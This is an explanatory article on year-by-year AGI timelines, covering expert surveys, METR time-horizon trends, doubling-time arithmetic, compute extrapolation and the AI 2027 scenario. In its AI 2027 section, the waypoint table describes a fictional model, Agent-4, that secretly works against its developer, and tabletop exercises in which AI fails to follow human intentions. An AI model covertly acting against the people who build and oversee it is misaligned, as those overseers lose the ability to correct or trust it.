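# Year-by-year timelines to AGI: forecasting forward, backcasting from a target date, and the limits of both

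## What is a year-by-year AGI timeline?

A year-by-year AGI timeline describes what artificial intelligence will be able to do each year from the present until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI here means AI that performs most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Some people write these timelines to predict what is coming. Others write them to plan around a date that may or may not be right, or to check whether a date someone else has announced is believable.

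One entry in a timeline might read, "By 2030, an AI system completes software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and succeeds at four in five of them." This forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the answers of a standing panel. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record at forecasting) put the 50% date at 2028, and the median member of the public put it at 2037. The forecast uses a measure from the testing organisation METR called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. At 80% success, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. Because the entry pairs a year with a measurable result,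 it can serve as a waypoint, a marker on the way to AGI that people can check by the predicted date.

### Distribution, scenario, forward timeline, backcast

People use the word "timeline" for at least four different things.

A probability distribution over arrival dates divides 100% among the years in which AGI might arrive and the possibility that it never does. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, but these figures don't describe what 2029 will look like.

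A scenario is one detailed, dated story of how events could unfold. Each added detail makes the full story less likely, because it is one more thing that can turn out false. A story with ten independent turns, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, says in the interview AXRP's *50* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working events out in detail yields specific hypotheses, which are worth having even when any particular one is unlikely.

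A forward timeline measures the present and extends a trend into later years. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers grade AI output on thousands of text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend persists, the authors project that by 2030 models will produce work that is just good enough 88% to 97% of the time on most text-based tasks.

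In a backcast, the author instead fixes the target date and works backward to what must already be true in each earlier year. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* starts from the date put forward by the AI company Anthropic and describes what the period up to 2027 would need to look like for that prediction to be likely. Its author gives the prediction around a 6% chance of coming true. So one can backcast from a date without believing in it, which is hard to do with a forward timeline because the AGI date is a result rather than an assumption.

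In practice, authors mix these approaches. They might pick a year from a distribution, backcast the waypoints to it, and write the result as a scenario. That scenario can't be more probable than the year was in the original distribution, however vivid the story is.

### Median year and modal year

Suppose a forecaster holds the following (invented) beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
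|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 12% | 20% |
| 2029 | 11% | 31% |
| 2030 | 9% | 40% |
| 2031 | 7% | 47% |
| 2032 | 6% | 53% |
| 2033–2050 | 27% | 80% |
| After 2050, or never | 20% | 100% |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2028. The median year, by which arrival is at least 50% likely, is 2032. They differ because the distribution is lopsided, since AGI can arrive only a little earlier than expected but much later. There is no average year because "never" has no date. This forecaster could reasonably set a scenario in 2028 because it is the most likely year, while thinking it 80% likely that AGI comes later or not at all.

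When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027 in April 2025, its forecasters saw 2027 as at or near the most likely single year for AGI (the mode), but Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians and reported the difference as a delay. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) compares medians with medians, and reports that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's had moved to December 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. Both had moved later by roughly two and a half to four years, but nobody had abandoned a confident forecast of 2027. Some of the newspapers also used the date that the group's computer model produces with every input set to its median value, which can differ considerably from the median of the model's many simulated runs.

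### What exactly is supposed to arrive

A forecast date for AGI means little unless the forecaster defines AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. The definition closest to the usage here comes from OpenAI's founding charter, which refers to most economically valuable work but doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make "most".

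Other definitions set a different threshold or measure something else. The AI Futures Project's "top-human-expert-dominating AI" has to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A definition from psychology splits general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and scores AI systems against a well-educated adult; GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. Some definitions focus mainly on one ability, such as automating nearly all of AI research, or doing original science from hypothesis to experiment. Others require a system to set and pursue complex goals of its own. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. A system that handles most paid desk work could count as AGI under the charter without having its own goals or speeding up economic growth.

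Sarma and colleagues add a distinction that I'd expect most readers to find more useful than any of the definitions.

Year-by-year AGI timelines separate three stages. In the first, a system gains a capability, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, people build that capability into widely used products and workflows. In the third, the effects on society become measurable in productivity, labour markets or national security. The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. The gaps can also be short, because software spreads over existing networks. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

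Computer scientists mostly forecast the existence of a capability, and economists mostly forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right, as Sarma and colleagues point out. One person can even hold both sorts of date at once. The author of the Astral Codex Ten post puts the median for capable AI at 2034, and separately gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Asked about capability, he can answer 2034; asked about use, something like 2044. (Medians of lopsided distributions don't add up exactly, so the second date is rough.)

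### One survey, two dates 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, contains the best-known example of two dates for what sounds like one event. In October 2023, the team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. That year was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour.

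The three stages can't explain the gap, because both survey questions carried the same instruction: "Think feasibility, not adoption." This rules out the explanation given by Sarma and colleagues, who write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, machines that beat people at every task should already be able to take over every occupation, or very nearly.

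Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know its cause, but they offer some possible explanations. Only the machine-intelligence question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The automation question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps picturing a specific job that is hard to automate leads respondents to give later dates.

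Changing only the question format also changed the answers. Respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. So the 69-year gap is weak evidence that researchers hold two considered views about two different events. Many of them probably had no settled date in mind, and part of the gap came from the wording of the question.

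AI Impacts, which runs the survey, published a new round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results as 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation. Both dates are earlier than in the previous round, but they are still 56 years apart.

### Where target dates come from

Authors who need a target date usually take it from a survey of experts, a forecasting platform, a modelling group or the head of an AI company. The platform they cite most often for AGI is Metaculus, which combines probabilities posted by its users. The table compares Metaculus's figure for the "first general AI system", taken from its question list of 26 July 2026, with other recent values. The last row, from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is for an earlier milestone than AGI.

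| Who answered, and when | What has to arrive | Median date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 | Portfolio |
| Panel of experts, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
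| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A system that passes a set of tests, robotics among them | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An automated coder: an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |

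The 2042 figure is older than its publication date suggests, because the researchers answered in December 2024. About 10% of those invited responded, and the analysis used 1,580 answers. The survey team thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names. The results can still be compared fairly safely with earlier rounds, because AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the surveys as very similar.

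The panel's rows are marked "if before 2100" because the institute asked two questions: how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they would do so if it happens. The median answer to the first was 80%, and the median year was 2050. If we treat these medians as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The experts put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. The panel's 2050 and Metaculus's 2032 have different conditions attached, as well as different tests for AGI.

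80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, argues that Metaculus's tests for AGI are both too strict and too loose. They include robotics, which lags behind other skills, so AI might do remote office work long before it passes. They don't require long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight, so a system could also pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The review also suggests that the forecasters may be people with an unusual interest in AI. Metaculus's forecast date fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, though it has been fairly steady recently.

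Modelling groups attach conditions to their forecasts too. The AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow it down could accept those forecasts and still expect AGI in a later year.

Company leaders tend to give the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI systems will be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. His description is close to high-level machine intelligence, which the surveyed researchers put at 2042. The two definitions don't differ enough to explain that gap, and Sarma and colleagues likewise report that people in the same organisation, looking at the same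 data, often reach very different conclusions. Leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they also raise money on what those systems may become, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each factor affects leaders' dates.

For some people, the target date has already passed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. 22.3% said that AGI exists now, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. The sample is small, and these short timelines are surprising given that 52.4% also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both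 questions, at least 18% said both that AGI exists or will arrive within five years and that it needs such a breakthrough.

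## How are present trends carried forward year by year?

Survey respondents name a date directly, but a forecaster building a forward timeline calculates one, using judgement to set up the calculation. The forecaster chooses a measurable quantity, fits a curve to its past values and reads off a value for each coming year. A bare number means little to most readers, so the forecaster also describes what an AI with that value could do. Finally, the forecaster adjusts for anything likely to slow the trend down or speed it up.

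Most AI benchmarks (standard tests) are poor choices for extrapolation because they have a maximum score. Once models get nearly everything right, scores level off even if the models are still improving. Task length has no maximum, which is a large part of why forecasters favor METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

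### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

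METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. For 21 tasks the researchers had no human times and used their own estimates. AI models then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to each model's results:

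P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model's chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's model o3, for example, had a horizon of 110 minutes at 50% success. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the gap for o3 is fivefold, the curve gives it an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and about a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

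People often misread a model's time horizon as how long it can work unattended, but AI agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

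### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. Of the later values, the one for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the one for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's headline result, citing The Information.

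| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | METR |
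| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | Metavert |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | | Faisal |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current figures differ somewhat from the January ones.

The growth rate of this series depends on the start date. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 7 and 17 respectively. Later readings are near four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives that figure for METR's earlier chart, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update.

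The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its suite in January, GPT-4's horizon fell, GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR's fit also assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that, between two minutes and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

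Leading models passed through that easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

### From a doubling time to a date

Once a forecaster has a doubling time, the rest is one line of arithmetic:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm counts doublings (log₂ of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8). If the present horizon is the 16 hours that METR reported in May 2026 and the target is a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 125-fold, which is just under seven doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, the horizon reaches the target after 620 days, in January 2028. If each takes 122 days, or four months, it does so in September 2028, and if each takes 196 days, in early 2030.

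The same calculation gives values for the years between. This table shows the 50% horizon at the end of each year, in hours of skilled human work.

| End of | Doubling every 89 days | Every 122 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 60 | 37 |
| 2027 | 1,700 | 490 | 130 |
| 2028 | 30,000 | 3,900 | 490 |
| 2029 | 520,000 | 31,000 | 1,800 |

The present value is uncertain. Sixteen hours is a lower bound, because METR's suite at the time had too few long tasks to measure anything higher reliably. If the true figure was 55 hours, the top of the interval, the September 2028 date would move about seven months earlier. The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the spread between individual people would move every horizon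 by a factor of 2.3. That is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month doubling time.

An error in the starting value shifts every later date by the same amount, whereas an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling. In ErnestScribbler's reanalyses, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The choice of starting year matters far more, since it can cut the doubling time from 196 days to 89, which brings the working-year date forward by two years.

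Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The longest horizon then was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. The 89-day doubling time would have given over 80 hours. Within two months, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

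The choice of target is a judgement, since nothing in METR's data marks 2,000 hours as the point where AGI begins. Kwa and colleagues used one working month, 167 hours, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the context of a job as they do. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 167 hours in June 2027, over a year before it reaches 2,000. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues, using the slower trend, estimated that it would reach 167 hours around mid-2029. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, applies the method to a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear, and leaves the choice to the reader. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two to two and a half doublings, or roughly eight to ten months at the four-month pace.

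### From hours to a description

A horizon of 3,900 hours, the middle entry for 2028, would describe an AI that can complete self-contained tasks with clear instructions that take a person new to the project about two years of full-time work. That is much narrower than doing a software engineer's job for two years, partly because people who already know a project can work much faster. When METR tested people on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained the code.

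A careful entry for the end of 2028 would therefore read: "On self-contained software projects that would take a capable newcomer about two years, AI succeeds half the time." The task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

The translation stops working further out. The 520,000 hours in the last row are about 260 years of one person's work. No engineer has ever done a task that long alone, so nobody could time a person on it, and it's hard to say what an AI would have to do to pass.

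### Three curves through the same points

All of these dates depend on the doubling time staying constant, as it does on an exponential curve. On a superexponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. An S-shaped (or logistic) curve starts out much like an exponential one and then levels off at a ceiling.

The next table uses invented horizons, in hours, for a model whose horizon has grown from about one hour to 16 in sixteen months. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 200 hours.

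| Months from now | Exponential | Superexponential | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| −12 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| −8 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| −4 | 8 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| +12 | 128 | 430 | 82 |
| +24 | 1,024 | 410,000 | 170 |
| +36 | 8,192 | No finite value | 196 |

Up to the present, the three curves differ from one another by at most about a quarter. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to more than twice the estimate, so measurements of that quality are too imprecise to distinguish the curves. Yet one curve reaches 2,000 hours in 28 months, another reaches it in 16 months, and the third never reaches it.

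The superexponential curve reaches an infinite time horizon after about 30 months. An infinite horizon makes sense if an AI can do anything a person can do, however long the task, because there would then be no task length at which it failed half the time. Kwa and colleagues accept that an AGI could technically have an infinite horizon.

METR uses the exponential curve, which fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (one kind of superexponential curve). METR rejects the S-shaped curve because growth hasn't slowed and because small differences in the early data lead to very different ceilings. The second is a good reason not to forecast with an S-curve, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling, since an S-curve in its early stages looks just like METR's data.

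So the choice of curve has to rest on reasons from outside the series. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research has a reason to prefer the superexponential curve, and the AI Futures Project's models allow for one. A shortage of money or electricity for larger models would be a reason to expect growth to slow.

### Adjusting for speed-ups and bottlenecks

The best evidence on AI speeding up its own development comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though that estimate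 is very uncertain.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. It also reports that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, trace much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

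If METR is right and AI has doubled the speed of research, halving a doubling time measured in 2026 would count the same acceleration twice, because the 2026 data already include models built with AI's help. Only a speed-up beyond the present one would justify an adjustment.

A trend that starts at 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every 122 days reaches a working year in September 2028. At the start of 2028, two doublings remain. If progress then becomes twice as fast, the date moves to May 2028. If it becomes half as fast, the date moves to May 2029. The slowdown delays the date by eight months, while the speed-up brings it forward by only four, which is one reason why a distribution of AGI dates has a long tail on the late side.

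METR saw no significant bottleneck for Anthropic over the following 12 months, but said it wasn't confident in this. Its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the visit.

### Extrapolating compute, algorithms and money

Other forward timelines extend trends in the inputs to AI development instead of its results. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. Investment pays for both. Forecasters multiply compute by efficiency to get "effective compute". If training compute quadruples each year and algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

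Sarma and colleagues think that these inputs have real predictive value. Compute follows the economics of hardware, investors are risking their own money, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have held up fairly well. But input trends can change. According to an OpenAI analysis that Kwa and colleagues cite, the compute in the largest training runs doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than elevenfold a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such inputs, later put the growth at four to five times a year.

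Estimating how much effective compute AGI needs is harder. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines based its estimate partly on how much computation the human brain does, and its median forecast for AGI was around 2050.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a simpler method in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), counting orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. From this he projected growth of three to six orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools, memory and time to think so that it can use abilities it already has.

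Aschenbrenner compared this total with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which had also been about five orders of magnitude. He likened that jump to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, and argued that another of the same size made it strikingly plausible that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

The counting is careful, but the date depends on comparing models with schoolchildren, which isn't a measurement. Equal jumps in effective compute need not bring equal jumps in ability. Even if they did, we would still have to decide whether one more jump from the level of a high-school student would reach that of an AI researcher.

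In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined electricity, chip production, training data and the delays inside very large computer clusters, and concluded that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. So physical limits alone didn't rule out the growth Aschenbrenner had expected. But in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found better returns in the later stages of training. GPT-5 still had the longest time horizon METR had measured up to then, so a forecaster who tracked only training compute would have mistaken this progress for a decline.

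Epoch AI also measures results, using a capabilities index that has risen by about 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, measures a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Both figures appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. This is close to the four-month figure, but it's only partly independent evidence because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

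### Is a longer software horizon a sign of general ability?

The usual objection to extrapolating METR's trend is that it measures how well AI does tidy software tasks, which is different from measuring progress to AGI. METR largely agrees. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and it warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. Most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score.

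The November update further supported the objection. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a program can check, so progress may well be fastest on that kind of work.

Naam makes the objection using figures from real work. He calculates that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google with 80% success. Benchmark trends predict tasks 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

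Defenders of the method reply that a forecast depends more on the trend than on the level. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate to the rest. METR has found similar exponential growth outside software, starting from different levels. If real work lags behind the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, the gap is about five doublings, which moves the forecast date about 20 months later.

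I think that reply works only if the gap stays constant, and Naam argues that it is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides figures for a rough check. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate on real research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If we draw METR's kind of curve through those figures, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. It doubles every five months, not much slower than on the benchmark. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

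Both sides are therefore partly right, because AI's chances on long tasks have improved quickly while the length of task that people can safely hand over has hardly changed. If each trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach a working year in late 2030 and the 80% horizon in the mid-2040s. Neither date is very reliable, because the estimates rest on only four percentages, the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. But a forecaster estimating when AI will work without supervision can't just add a few months to the date from the 50% trend.

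## How did AI 2027 turn trends into a dated story?

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, starts from METR's time-horizon trend and describes what might follow, season by season and then month by month. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) in December 2027. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style.

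### One period at a time

The authors wrote the part up to mid-2025, then the period after that, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. This version is a forward timeline because they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. Each period had to follow from the one before. For example, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, which is partly why the leading Chinese company is only two months behind in August.

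About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people also shaped the text. In each exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours simulating the development of AGI, starting in April 2027 of the story, just after OpenBrain has built an AI that outperforms its best programmers. AI Futures Project starts there because it regards this as the last period in the scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. The AI followed human intentions in some sessions but not in others, and a few sessions escalated to a third world war. The authors could use the exercises to explore what governments and companies might do, but they still had to choose one course of events.

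### The waypoints

The last column of this table gives the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research advances with AI help than without it.

| Date in the story | What happens | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order a meal or add up a budget, but they often bungle tasks | |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research | |
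| Early 2026 | Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but fails at simple long tasks | 1.5 |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise its AI research and gathers its chips at one huge site | |
| Late 2026 | AI throws the job market for junior software engineers into turmoil | |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | |
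| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3 | |
| August 2027 | The White House asks for a plan to attack Chinese data centres, as a last resort | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and secretly works against OpenBrain | 50 |
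| October 2027 | A whistleblower tells the press, and a committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 | |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence arrives, if the committee decides to carry on | |

Kokotajlo and Lifland attach test scores to the early entries in footnotes, so readers can check them. They forecast that agents in mid-2025 would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. For early 2026 they forecast 80% on OSWorld. They also expected AI to match a top professional hacking team on tasks that take the team four hours. The entries for 2027 have few tests of this kind and rely mainly on the multiplier.

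### Straight lines until 2026

The AI Futures Project regards the story up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, partly because 2026 was nearer and partly because the method changes after that. For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends straight lines drawn through past growth in computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores. For 2027 it bends the lines upward, because by then AI is expected to be noticeably speeding up AI research.

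Small errors matter more once AI models help build their successors. If the AI of January 2027 is a little less useful than expected, the next model comes later, which delays the one after it too. In a straight-line extrapolation, overestimating one model's usefulness wouldn't delay later models.

During 2027, the story's AIs go from being able to do most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at every task. AI 2027 describes this pace as roughly its authors' median guess, but says the change could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. If it began in January 2027, it could therefore end anywhere from mid-March 2027 to the end of 2031. The starting date is also uncertain, so the monthly headings are far more precise than the forecast behind them.

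### How the multiplier works

A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The measure covers the whole research process, including the time spent running experiments, so an enormous workforce can have a modest effect. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because coding was only one of the constraints on it. AI 2027 calls the fourfold figure an uncertain best guess in its footnotes.

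The multiplier applies only to algorithms. The authors assume that about half of ordinary AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal speed. For June 2027, when the multiplier is 10, the overall speed-up is:

½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5

So one calendar month brings five and a half months of ordinary progress, which the authors round to about five.

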